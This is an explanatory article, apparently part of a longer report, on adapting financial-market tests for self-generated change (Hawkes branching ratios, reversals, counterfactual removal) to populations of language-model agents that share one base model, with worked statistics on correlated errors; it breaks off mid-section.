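# Using market tests for self-generated change on populations of language-model agents

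## What the three market tests measure and what changes with language-model agents

When many members of a population change their behavior at almost the same moment, they may be responding to something that reached all of them or reacting to one another. Finance researchers call the second kind of change endogenous, or self-generated. The problem of telling them apart comes up constantly in markets, where a share may lose a tenth of its value in a few minutes because of news about the company or because traders are selling in reaction to other traders' sales. Researchers have three tests for this. The branching ratio measures how many further events each event sets off. The reversal test checks whether a sudden move later undoes itself. Counterfactual removal reruns the episode without a suspected cause and compares the outcomes.

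Organisations have begun to run groups of software agents built on large language models, and these groups, like markets, can change their behaviour abruptly. An analyst might use the market tests to find out why, but agents differ from traders in two ways. Their behaviour usually has no price attached, so the analyst has no benchmark for judging whether a move is too large. Many agents can also run on the same trained model, so they can all do the same thing at once without any contact with each other.

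### What each test shows in a market

An event is a dated change that a researcher chooses to count. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) counted changes in the mid-price of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index from 1998 to 2010. The mid-price is the average of the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller asks. They did not use the price of the last trade because it moves between those two quotes even when the balance of supply and demand has not changed. They counted 24.3 million events.

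An outside cause is one that originates outside the population, which for a market is mainly news. Peer feedback is change that members produce by reacting to what they see other members do or say. Under the ideal form of the efficient-market hypothesis, prices absorb news almost immediately and reflect nothing else, so a crash always results from very bad news. Filimonov and Sornette cite two findings against this: prices move far more than news about dividends would justify, and studies that match price moves to news releases can explain only a small fraction of the moves.

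To put a number on the rest, they used a Hawkes process, a model of event times that Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy (2015), in *Hawkes processes in finance*, trace to work of the 1970s on earthquakes. Events arrive at a background rate, and each event raises the rate of further events for a while, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. If n is 0.5, an outside event triggers half an event on average, that half triggers a quarter, and so on. The chain adds up to one triggered event for each outside event, so triggered events make up half of the total. In general each outside event brings with it

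$$n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-n}$$

triggered events, and their share of all events is n itself. That identity holds while n stays below 1 and the background rate stays constant. It let Filimonov and Sornette read n as the fraction of price changes that the market generated from within. On their fit, outside information accounted for about 70% of price changes in 1998 and for less than 30% from 2007. The number permits an inference about quantity and no more. A high n would mean that most price changes followed from earlier ones, and would leave open whether the traders were wrong to react.

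The reversal test measures whether a price change is later undone. Suppose a share falls because holders were frightened by each other's sales, while the company's prospects stayed the same. Once the selling stops, the price is low relative to what the share will earn, so buyers step in and the price tends to recover. A fall that follows real bad news should last. In a market, a reversal is therefore a sign of overreaction, though an imperfect one, since fresh good news can also raise a price.

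Of the three tests, counterfactual removal supports the most direct inference because it tests causation rather than correlation. If a crash disappears when the researcher removes one group of traders and keeps everything else the same, the crash depended on that group. Nobody can rerun a real trading day, so in finance the test requires a simulated market, and its result is only as reliable as the simulation.

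### A population that runs on one model

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent as a large language model joined to software that lets it act. The base model is a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. A prompt gives the agent a role and instructions, tools let it search, run code or call other programs, and a memory carries information between steps. Many agents work in a loop, drafting a plan, acting, taking in the result and drafting again. An operator can start any number of agents on the same base model. Reid and colleagues call this the status quo, since making agents different takes resources and gives up the convenience of a standard system.

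Copies of one model compute the same probabilities when given the same input, but the software draws each output at random from those probabilities, so two agents with the same input may act differently. A small change in the input's wording can also shift the probabilities.

In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 coding agents on one base model. All of them use a software library, A, in the programs they write, and they can see some of one another's work. A security advisory alleges a flaw in library A. Within 40 minutes, 600 of the agents switch to a rival, library B, and the other 400 stay with A. The natural event to count is a switch, which gives 600 events at an average of 15 a minute. The company wants to know what made the 600 switch and whether they should have.

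### Four causes of a sudden joint change

The simplest possibility is that the agents respond correctly to an outside cause. Library A has the flaw, the advisory describes it accurately, the flaw affects the programs these agents write, and each agent that switches does so for that reason. The evidence then explains the switch, so agents on quite different models, or competent human programmers, would tend to switch too.

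Now suppose that the advisory concerns an old version of library A, which none of the agents use. The version number appears in the second paragraph, and the base model tends to give it too little weight when the first paragraph is alarming. Each agent reads the advisory alone, yet many make the same mistake. This is a shared-model response, in which agents that have had no contact make the same change because they share a model that reads the input in the same way. Chance also plays a role, so not every agent need switch. If the model has a 60% chance of switching after reading that text, about 600 of 1,000 isolated agents will switch. Reid and colleagues call the general hazard monoculture collapse and illustrate it with a hypothetical bank-fraud system. Five specialised agents, all variants of one base model, miss the same new kind of fraud, and the system reports high confidence because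 all five agree.

Peer feedback could produce the same count. A few dozen agents switch, others see the new library in their colleagues' code or messages and follow, and their switches prompt more. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias. They treat it separately from monoculture because it arises while agents interact, whereas monoculture is already present in the agents' specification. They add that agreement can strengthen itself, since each agent that joins the majority adds to the pressure on the rest.

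The advisory may also have played no part in the move. If all the agents check their libraries on the hour, or if the operator has just installed a model version that favours library B, many of them will move together. An update is a cause from outside the population, but it carries no information about library A. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and advise operators to retest every updated agent. Market activity also follows a daily schedule, with heavy trading near the open and the close. Bacry and colleagues note that a Hawkes model can allow for this with a background rate that varies over the day.

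Several causes can also operate at once. For example, 100 agents might move because of the advisory's merits, another 200 because they misread it, and 300 because they followed the moves they saw.

### Where the market's division breaks down

The market vocabulary sorts causes into those from outside (news) and those from within (feedback). These categories work well enough for a correct reading of the advisory, which is an outside cause, and for a spread from agent to agent, which is feedback. A schedule or an update can count as an outside cause once the analyst knows when it happened. The shared misreading fits neither category. It isn't feedback, because no agent influenced another. The advisory triggered the switch from outside but doesn't explain it, because a careful reader would have stayed with library A. The difference came from the base model, which is part of every agent.

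People who call a market move "outside" usually mean both that traders did not set one another off and that the move reflects real information. Treating these claims as one does limited harm when traders read the news separately and err in different directions, because many of the errors cancel. It does more harm when traders rely on the same risk software, so agents differ from traders only in degree. The difference is large, though, because a thousand copies of one model given the same text have no reason to err in different directions.

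A Hawkes process also has no suitable category for a misreading that many agents share. Several hundred independent responses to one advisory arrive in a burst. If the analyst lets the background rate jump when the advisory appears, the fit counts those responses as outside events, just as it would count a sound reaction to news. If the analyst holds the background rate constant, the model can account for the burst only by letting events trigger other events, so the fit yields a high n even though the agents never interacted.

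### Manski's three explanations for likeness

Economists faced a similar problem in studying schools and neighbourhoods, where members of a group tend to behave alike. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, builds on his 1993 analysis to separate three explanations. In an endogenous interaction, a person's behaviour varies with the behaviour of the group, as when a pupil does better because the other pupils do better. In a contextual interaction, it varies with characteristics that members bring to the group, such as the social and economic make-up of the school. Correlated effects, which Manski calls "a nonsocial phenomenon", occur when pupils achieve alike without influencing one another, because they have the same teachers or come from similar families.

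The distinction matters for interventions because endogenous interactions create a feedback loop, while contextual interactions and correlated effects do not. If a school tutors some of its pupils and achievement spreads through endogenous interactions, the tutored pupils' progress raises the achievement of the others, which then raises the tutored pupils' achievement further.

In Manski's scheme, peer feedback among agents is an endogenous interaction. A contextual interaction would occur if an agent became readier to switch because its neighbours' role descriptions named them as security auditors, regardless of what those neighbours then did. The other causes are all correlated effects, which Manski defines to cover people who face similar environments or have similar individual characteristics. The advisory and the timetable are part of the agents' shared environment, and the base model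 is a shared individual characteristic. His scheme therefore has a category for the shared base model, and the market scheme does not. But his scheme separates effects that need contact between agents from those that don't, so it classes a correct reading and a shared misreading together as correlated effects.

Even that distinction is hard to draw from behaviour alone. Manski (1993) calls this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. A group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so the two move together whether or not one affects the other, like a person and their mirror image. Manski found that researchers can't infer anything about group influence unless they already know who belongs to which group. Even then, whether they can infer it depends on how group membership relates to the other factors that affect behaviour.

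Identical agents are close to the worst case, as a small calculation shows. Let s be the share of agents that switch, a the share that would switch on their own reading, and b the strength with which the group's share pulls on each member. In a simple version of Manski's linear model,

$$s = a + bs, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

The company observes s = 0.6. That fits a = 0.6 and b = 0, which means no peer feedback. It also fits a = 0.3 with b = 0.5, and a = 0.15 with b = 0.75, where three quarters of the switches would vanish if the agents could not see each other. Manski (1991), in the working paper *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proved for the linear model that behavioural data cannot determine b when group membership determines the members' relevant attributes. Agents with the same model, prompt and tools have essentially no other attributes. If a researcher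 regresses each agent's choice on the group's average, the coefficient will be one, which looks like a perfect relation but follows from arithmetic alone. Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, calls outcome-on-outcome estimates of this kind "vacuous" when no other variables enter.

### Why the order of events does not settle it

An operator's log records which agent switched first and which agents could see it, but this is seldom enough to show that one agent's switch caused another's. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) explain why in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. They start with the question parents ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Ian may jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. The two may instead have become friends through a shared taste for thrills that also leads both to jump. Or both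 may be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying.

Friends tend to be alike, which is called homophily, and this can be confused with influence when the traits they share are unrecorded. If Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's earlier behaviour is evidence of his own hidden trait and therefore of Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past will therefore predict Ian's future even if Joey has no influence on him. Shalizi and Thomas show that controlling for Ian's own past does not remove this confusion, and neither does assuming that every relation is linear.

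When Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, regression estimates of influence can differ by direction even if neither influences the other. Other researchers had hoped to use direction to detect influence, since influence should run only one way in a one-sided friendship. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people in which hidden traits alone drove both the friendships and the outcomes. Across 5,000 runs, the estimates still differed by direction, and in about 77% of runs the difference had the sign that researchers had taken for evidence of influence.

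*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes homophily, in which similar people form ties, from environmental confounding, in which people who share ties also share exposures. In a population of agents on one base model, the model itself cannot produce homophily in the strict sense, because a trait that every agent has does not affect who is tied to whom. Environmental confounding remains, and the common model makes it worse because the agents respond alike to the same exposure. Homophily can still arise from traits that vary between agents. For example, agents that work on login code may read the same project channel and also be more sensitive to security warnings, in which case one agent's switch will predict another's without having caused it.

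Operators have advantages that sociologists lack. Shalizi and Thomas note that influence becomes measurable if the researcher can observe either the traits that drive behaviour or the traits that drive the ties. A company that assigned its agents to channels by a written rule knows what drives the ties, provided the agents have not since formed ties of their own. Shalizi and Thomas also mention a design that adds a third person, who is as similar to Ian as Joey is but has no influence on him. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than the third person's does, the difference is presumably due to influence. An isolated run, in which an agent gets the same task and the same news but sees nothing of other agents, serves a similar purpose. Another test is to restrain Joey, which changes what Ian does only if there is contagion. That experiment is usually impractical with people, but with software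 the main obstacle is often cost.

### Cause and justification

Even if the company establishes that most of the 600 switches came from peer feedback, it still does not know whether library A is safe. A change is justified if the available evidence supports it, however it spread. Manski makes a related point about imitation, which may come from a wish to act like others or from a sense that they know more. He offers the American crack epidemic as a plausible case of the second. Young people in the 1980s may have taken up the drug after seeing others enjoy it, and young people in the 1990s may have refused it after seeing what it did to addicts. If so, observing peers first spread a mistaken belief about the drug and later corrected it.

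The library case can go any of four ways:

| | The evidence supports the switch | The evidence does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents act without contact** | Each agent reads an accurate advisory about the version it uses | Each agent overlooks that the advisory concerns an old version |
| **Agents follow one another** | One agent runs a test, reproduces the flaw and posts the result, and others act on it | One agent announces a flaw it has not checked, and others repeat the claim |

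A switch is justified if the evidence available at the time supported it, even if it later proves unnecessary. If a normally reliable source published a detailed advisory and withdrew it a week later, the agents that had already acted on it were still justified.

The remedies differ from cell to cell. Cutting the channels between agents would stop an unchecked claim from spreading, but it would also have kept a true test result from hundreds of agents that needed it. It would do nothing about a misreading that every agent makes independently.

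## Measuring how alike the agents are before they interact

Before an analyst attributes a sudden joint change to contact between agents, it helps to know how similarly they would have changed without it. Running the agents without letting them see each other provides that baseline. Any similarity in these runs comes from the shared model, prompt and tools, or from inputs so clear that any competent reader would respond the same way.

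### Running the agents apart

The company in the library example would start by collecting a few hundred security advisories, only some of which justify leaving a library. It would show each advisory to many agents, one at a time, and record whether each agent switched and whether that was the right decision. This gives each agent one row of ones and zeros for its switches and another for its errors, with one entry per advisory. The correlation between two agents' error rows is 1 if they err on exactly the same advisories, and 0 if an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. The average correlation over all pairs of agents is the pairwise correlation, ρ.

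*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this procedure to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, and estimates stabilized after about 200 questions. Questions that are hard for every model could also raise the correlation, so Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which the annotators had disagreed to a similar degree. Shuffling keeps each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between models. The average correlation in the shuffled data was only 0.06.

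Every run also needs its own random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable clustering of one model's errors across questions when each answer was drawn independently. The errors did cluster when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. An analyst who reuses seeds may therefore measure clustering that the test set-up created.

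For copies of one agent, ρ has a simple interpretation. Their answers to one input are draws from a single distribution, as *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes, so each copy switches on advisory x with the same probability, p<sub>x</sub>, independently of the others. The copies' answers correlate only because that probability differs from one advisory to the next. If p is its average over all advisories,

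$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_x)}{p(1-p)}.$$

If the model has a 60% chance of switching on every advisory, ρ is 0, even though the agents are identical. If it always switches on half of the advisories and never on the other half, ρ is 1. ρ therefore depends on the inputs as well as the agents, and a value measured on one set of inputs may not hold on another.

### Choices that change the measured correlation

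The company can compute ρ from the switches or from the errors. Switches are the right choice for predicting how widely the population's behaviour will swing, because justified moves count too, while errors are better for finding shared misreadings. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models only on questions that both got wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same problem for repeated runs of one model. An accurate model accepts correct items and rejects incorrect ones, so its runs look highly correlated if the analyst pools the two groups. Calculating the correlation separately for each group avoids this, which here means separating advisories that justify a switch from those that don't. Scoring errors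 requires trusted answers, however, and a record of only right and wrong doesn't show whether two agents made the same mistake.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, strongly affects how alike copies of one model are. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, varied it for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.85 at temperature 0.3 to 0.54 at 1.0, while accuracy stayed near 70%. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. Extra randomness makes copies differ without improving any copy's understanding of the question, so a test at a high temperature can hide a shared tendency, and a test near zero can exaggerate its effect. The company should test at the temperature it uses in deployment. Temperature seems to matter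 less between different models, since Kohli raised it from 0 to 0.5 and the correlation hardly changed.

Operators often try to create variety by giving agents different personas, which are roles or characters described in the prompt. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten agents roles such as skeptic and domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which still left the agents far from independent. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested 50 personas on 14 models and found that personas moved the models closer to human behaviour, but the models still did much worse than people where the task called for diverging answers. Adding detail to the personas may not help much either, since *More Is Not More* (2026) found that the gain in diversity levels off early. If the deployed agents have personas, the isolated runs should use them too. The runs should also be compared by the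 agents' decisions, since agents can express one idea in different words and so look more diverse than they are, as Reid and colleagues warn.

Real advisories resemble the agents' actual work, but the company may not know the right answer to each, and the model may have learned the outcome during training. With constructed advisories, the company knows the answers and can change one feature at a time, such as moving the version number into the first paragraph. But a set that is mostly traps will tend to raise ρ. Begin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own questions, which come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Reid and colleagues suggest giving all agents both familiar and novel cases, since agents that vary on familiar cases may all fail on novel ones. Averaging over the whole set would hide that difference.

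### How many independent agents the population is worth

Let S be the share of N agents that switch. Each agent's decision has variance p(1−p), and each pair of decisions has covariance ρp(1−p). There are N agents and N(N−1) ordered pairs, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\frac{1}{N^2}\Big[Np(1-p)+N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p)\Big]=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

The share among M independent agents would have variance p(1−p)/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent agents:

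$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out this derivation and notes that the formula is exact when all agents have the same p and all pairs have the same ρ, and approximate otherwise. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a population with ρ = 0.4 is never equivalent to more than 2.5 independent agents.

Begin and colleagues provide a check on real models. They were studying prediction markets, in which participants bet on the answers to questions and the price combines their bets. The averaging works best if participants err independently. To see whether language models do, the researchers ran four small models separately: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. Each question offered one correct and one incorrect answer, with 50 questions per trial. Two runs of the same model had an average error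 correlation of 0.679, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Runs of different models had a correlation of 0.396. For ten agents the formula gives

$$\frac{10}{1+9(0.679)}\approx 1.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10}{1+9(0.396)}\approx 2.2.$$

Their headline correlation of 0.70 comes from a different set-up, where Llama agents traded in a market and saw the current price. It may therefore include some peer feedback, so the separate runs are the better baseline. When copies were added to the markets, from 5 agents up to 40, the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and accuracy was no better than that of one agent working alone.

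The same study traces much of the likeness to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which developers train a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one in each pair. It compared publicly available versions of models from before and after this stage, which was done with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Model | ρ before DPO | ρ after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
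|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The third comparison is the weakest because the starting model was barely better than guessing, and guesses don't correlate. The Tulu results are stronger evidence that preference optimisation makes copies of one model err together more often, but they don't show that it teaches the copies new shared mistakes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a particular wrong answer before this training and a 95% chance afterwards. Its copies will then give the same wrong answer more often, even though the model already made that mistake before the training. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect.

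The finding also doesn't explain why different models resemble one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with another preference-based method. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 before training to 0.153 after. The test was small, with 100 training steps on about 200 examples, and they conclude only that this training did not reproduce the much stronger correlations they found among leading commercial models.

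A single effective number can also be misleading when a subgroup fails together. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers so that the models most sensitive to the order of the options were wrong on the same items. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though majority decisions became less reliable. The library company could have this problem if only its agents working on login code misread a certain kind of advisory, so it should measure ρ within teams as well as across the whole population.

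### How far the share can move without contact

The square root of the variance above gives the typical spread of the population share from one input to another:

$$\mathrm{SD}(S)=\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)}.$$

Suppose the company's tests show that an advisory makes half of its 1,000 agents switch on average, and that the correlation between their switches is 0.4. The standard deviation of the share that switches is then about 32 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points if the agents were independent. One advisory might move 18% of the agents and the next 82%, each only one standard deviation from the average. Swings of that size can occur without any contact between agents, and the bursts they produce can also raise a fitted branching ratio.

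Adding agents barely narrows the spread. The second term in the brackets comes from randomness in individual draws and shrinks as N grows. The first term does not shrink, because it reflects how the model's tendency changes with its input.

The count varies much less when the same advisory is repeated. If each agent has a 60% chance of switching, as in the library example, the standard deviation is only 1.5 percentage points, or about 15 of the 1,000 agents. Repeated tests would nearly always give a count between 570 and 630. The population's response can therefore be highly predictable for any one advisory and still vary widely between advisories. To judge a particular event, the company should compare it with isolated runs on that same advisory. The wider spread across advisories describes what to expect when the next advisory is unknown.

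The standard deviation also does not show how the share of agents that switch is distributed across inputs. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all agents copy one common answer with some probability and otherwise choose independently. If that probability is 0.4 and half of the answers are switches, the agents all switch or all stay on 40% of inputs and split roughly evenly on the rest. Every pair has a correlation of 0.4, so the standard deviation is again 32 points. A population whose share varied smoothly between low and high values could have the same standard deviation, but a histogram of the share across inputs would distinguish the two cases. In Kohli's data, all nine models were right on 290 of 1,000 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one question.

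### Another provider's model as a control

If agents that share a base model all misread an advisory, a natural check is to give the same text to a model from another company. This won't reveal the error if the second model makes the same mistake, and several studies suggest it might.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro cautions that the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Excluding every question that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence left 414 questions, with an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. This makes exposure to the outcomes an unlikely explanation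 for the correlations, though the filter would miss an outcome that only one model had learned.

A bigger reservation is that Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is coded as 1 or 0. Every forecaster's error contains the same outcome, so surprising events push all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their reasoning. The high correlations therefore reflect both similar readings of the questions and the difficulty of predicting events.

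Kim and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. These percentages are agreement rates, so they can't replace ρ in the formula for the effective number.

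Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56. In a wider comparison, the correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. Between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, it was only 0.07. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that an average correlation can understate how often all the models are wrong at once. In one of its pools, all 15 models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations implied, and the excess remained when the pool was limited to one model per company.

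A low correlation alone does not make a model a good control. If two models each err with probability q and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second errs when the first does is q + ρ(1−q). With q = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, close to the figures for the three leading models, that chance is about 60%, compared with 8% for independent models. The second model's agreement is therefore weak reassurance. Its disagreement is informative, because it would contradict the first model about 40% of the time when the first was wrong and less than 4% of the time when the first was right. The open-weight models in the same study were right only about 66% of the time. Despite the low correlation, such a model would contradict the first about 55% of the time when the first was wrong and 33% when the first was right, so its disagreement is much less informative.

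The best way for the company to choose a control is to measure accuracy and shared errors on its own kind of advisory. If it lacks trusted answers, the method in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) may help narrow the candidates. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' texts compress together than apart, since texts with similar patterns compress well together. They corrected these distances for character frequency, then compared them with the models' shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose texts differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers, even after accounting for the models' ability and the meaning of their texts. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Agreement on wrong answers,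 measured above chance, fell from 0.17 among the most similar pairs to 0.09 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs tended to fail together. The study also tested models without the tools and memory that agents use.

In the library case, suppose a well-chosen second model almost never switches libraries in response to the advisory when run alone, while 60% of the company's agents do. The difference suggests that the cause is how the agents' base model interprets the text, and the company should check whether the advisory applies to its version of library A. If the second model switches just as often, the advisory may be sound, or both models may have missed the version number. The company can find out which only by checking the advisory against the installed version.

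## How a branching ratio is estimated and how markets got it wrong

Isolated runs show how far a population can swing without contact. The branching ratio, n, is supposed to measure the contact, and it can be estimated from the times of events alone. Finance researchers have repeatedly estimated it for the E-mini S&P 500 future, a heavily traded contract. Two teams fitted a Hawkes process to the late 1990s, and one put n at about 0.3 while the other put it at about 1. They disagreed mainly because they made different choices about how long an event's influence lasts and how to handle a changing background rate. Anyone who fits a Hawkes process to another population must also decide both things.

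### The Hawkes intensity

The intensity of a Hawkes process is the rate at which events arrive at time t, given everything that has happened before:

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+n\sum_{t_i<t}h(t-t_i).$$

The background rate is μ. The sum runs over all earlier events, at times t<sub>i</sub>. The function h, called the kernel, spreads each event's influence over the time that follows. The area under h is 1, so each event triggers n others on average, and the shape of h determines how soon they arrive.

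A common choice is the exponential kernel, h(u) = βe<sup>−βu</sup>, where u is the delay and 1/β is the memory time. With this kernel, about 63% of triggered events arrive within one memory time and 95% within three. A power-law kernel falls more slowly, so a few triggered events arrive after very long delays.

The average rate follows in two steps if μ and n are constant and n is below 1. Call the average rate Λ. Since each event triggers n others, triggered events arrive at an average rate of nΛ. Adding the background gives

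$$\Lambda=\mu+n\Lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Lambda=\frac{\mu}{1-n}.$$

Each initial event leads, directly or indirectly, to an average of n/(1−n) triggered events, so a cascade that starts with I events has an expected size of I/(1−n), including the initial events. The expected size per initial event is 2 at n = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so when n is close to 1, a small error in n produces a large error in the estimated cascade size.

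The formula for Λ has the same form as Manski's s = a/(1−b), so it leaves the same ambiguity. In the library example, an average of 15 switches a minute fits a background rate of 15 with n = 0, a rate of 7.5 with n = 0.5, or a rate of 1.5 with n = 0.9. A Hawkes fit uses the timing of the switches to distinguish these cases. If the background rate is constant, outside events occur at random times, while triggered events cluster after earlier ones.

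### Estimating n from parent probabilities

A list of event times does not record which events triggered which. One way to estimate n is to start with a guess for μ, n and the kernel, then calculate how likely each event is to have come from each possible source. The rate at the moment of event j is a sum of contributions from the background and from every earlier event, so each source's probability is its share of that sum:

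$$p_{0j}=\frac{\mu}{\lambda(t_j)},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{n\,h(t_j-t_i)}{\lambda(t_j)}.$$

Here p<sub>0j</sub> is the probability that event j belongs to the background, and p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that it is a child of event i, meaning that event i triggered it directly.

Suppose three events occur at 0, 1 and 1.5 minutes, the record ends at 3 minutes, and the kernel is exponential with a memory time of one minute. The starting values are μ = 0.5 per minute and n = 0.6. At the third event, the background contributes 0.50 to the rate, the first event contributes 0.13 and the second contributes 0.36. The third event therefore has a 50% chance of being background, a 13% chance of being a child of the first and a 36% chance of being a child of the second. The second event has a 69% chance of being background and a 31% chance of being a child of the first. The first event must be background,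 because nothing precedes it in the record.

These probabilities give new estimates of μ and n. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, writes the update as

$$n_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_{i<j}p_{ij}}{\sum_i F_i},\qquad \mu_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_j p_{0j},$$

where T is the length of the record and F<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of event i's expected children that would arrive before the record ends. In the example, the expected number of children is 0.81. The three events count as only 2.59 parents, because the record stops before all their children could appear. The new n is 0.81/2.59, or 0.31, and the new μ is 0.73. The analyst recalculates the probabilities with these values and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. If the memory time is fixed, they settle on the values that make the recorded times most probable, whatever the starting guess.

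A high p<sub>ij</sub> means only that event j came at a plausible delay after event i. The calculation uses no information about whether anyone responsible for event j saw event i.

### The rise of n in US index futures

Filimonov and Sornette (2012) used an exponential kernel and a constant background rate. To limit the effect of the daily trading pattern, they fitted the model in short windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, which they moved forward five minutes at a time. A ten-minute window held about 150 price changes on average in 1998 and 890 in 2008. The data had times only to the nearest second, so they spread events with the same time stamp randomly across that second.

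To check the fit, they rescaled time so that the events would arrive independently at a constant rate if the model were right. The check rejected 0.12% of the 10-minute fits, 12.64% of the 30-minute fits and more than half of the one-hour fits. They attributed the higher rejection rates to changes in activity within the longer windows. But shorter windows also contain fewer events, which makes the test less likely to detect a wrong model.

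The estimated n stayed around 0.3 until mid-2000, climbed to 0.6 by the autumn of 2002 and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. Filimonov and Sornette linked the rise to algorithmic trading, which spread over the same period. To test whether n was only tracking the amount of activity, they kept each day's number of price changes but randomized their times, and the rise disappeared. This shows that the rise in n reflected bunching of price changes, but it does not show what caused the bunching.

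They then compared two sharp falls in 2010. On 27 April, shares fell after the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Greece and Portugal. On 6 May, a large order set off a burst of algorithmic trading and the flash crash. Trading volume was similar on the two days, but n stayed in its normal range on 27 April and rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 on 6 May. By the cascade formula, this is a rise from about 3.6 to 20 events per initial event. By 14:30 on 6 May, n had already left its normal range, while trading rates still looked much as they had on 27 April.

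The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on two days that the researchers picked afterwards. It is also little evidence of how well n would work as a warning signal. A trading session contains about 80 overlapping windows, so if the normal range is set so that 5% of ordinary windows exceed it, n would exceed it in about four windows on an ordinary day. A jump in the background rate within a window could also raise the fitted n, although the fall of 27 April shows that heavy trading on bad news does not always have this effect.

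### The dispute over n = 1

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted the same contract over two-month periods with a power-law kernel. They found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. At exactly n = 1, a state called criticality, the average rate μ/(1−n) can be finite only if μ is zero. In a market close to that point, earlier price changes would trigger nearly all later ones.

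They argued that the earlier result arose because a 30-minute window misses slow reactions. Traders reacted more slowly in 1998, so much of the triggering fell outside the window. As trading sped up, more of it fell inside, and the fitted n rose even though the total amount of triggering had not changed. Filimonov and Sornette had themselves warned that short windows make the estimate of n too low, because a child whose parent occurred before the window looks like a background event.

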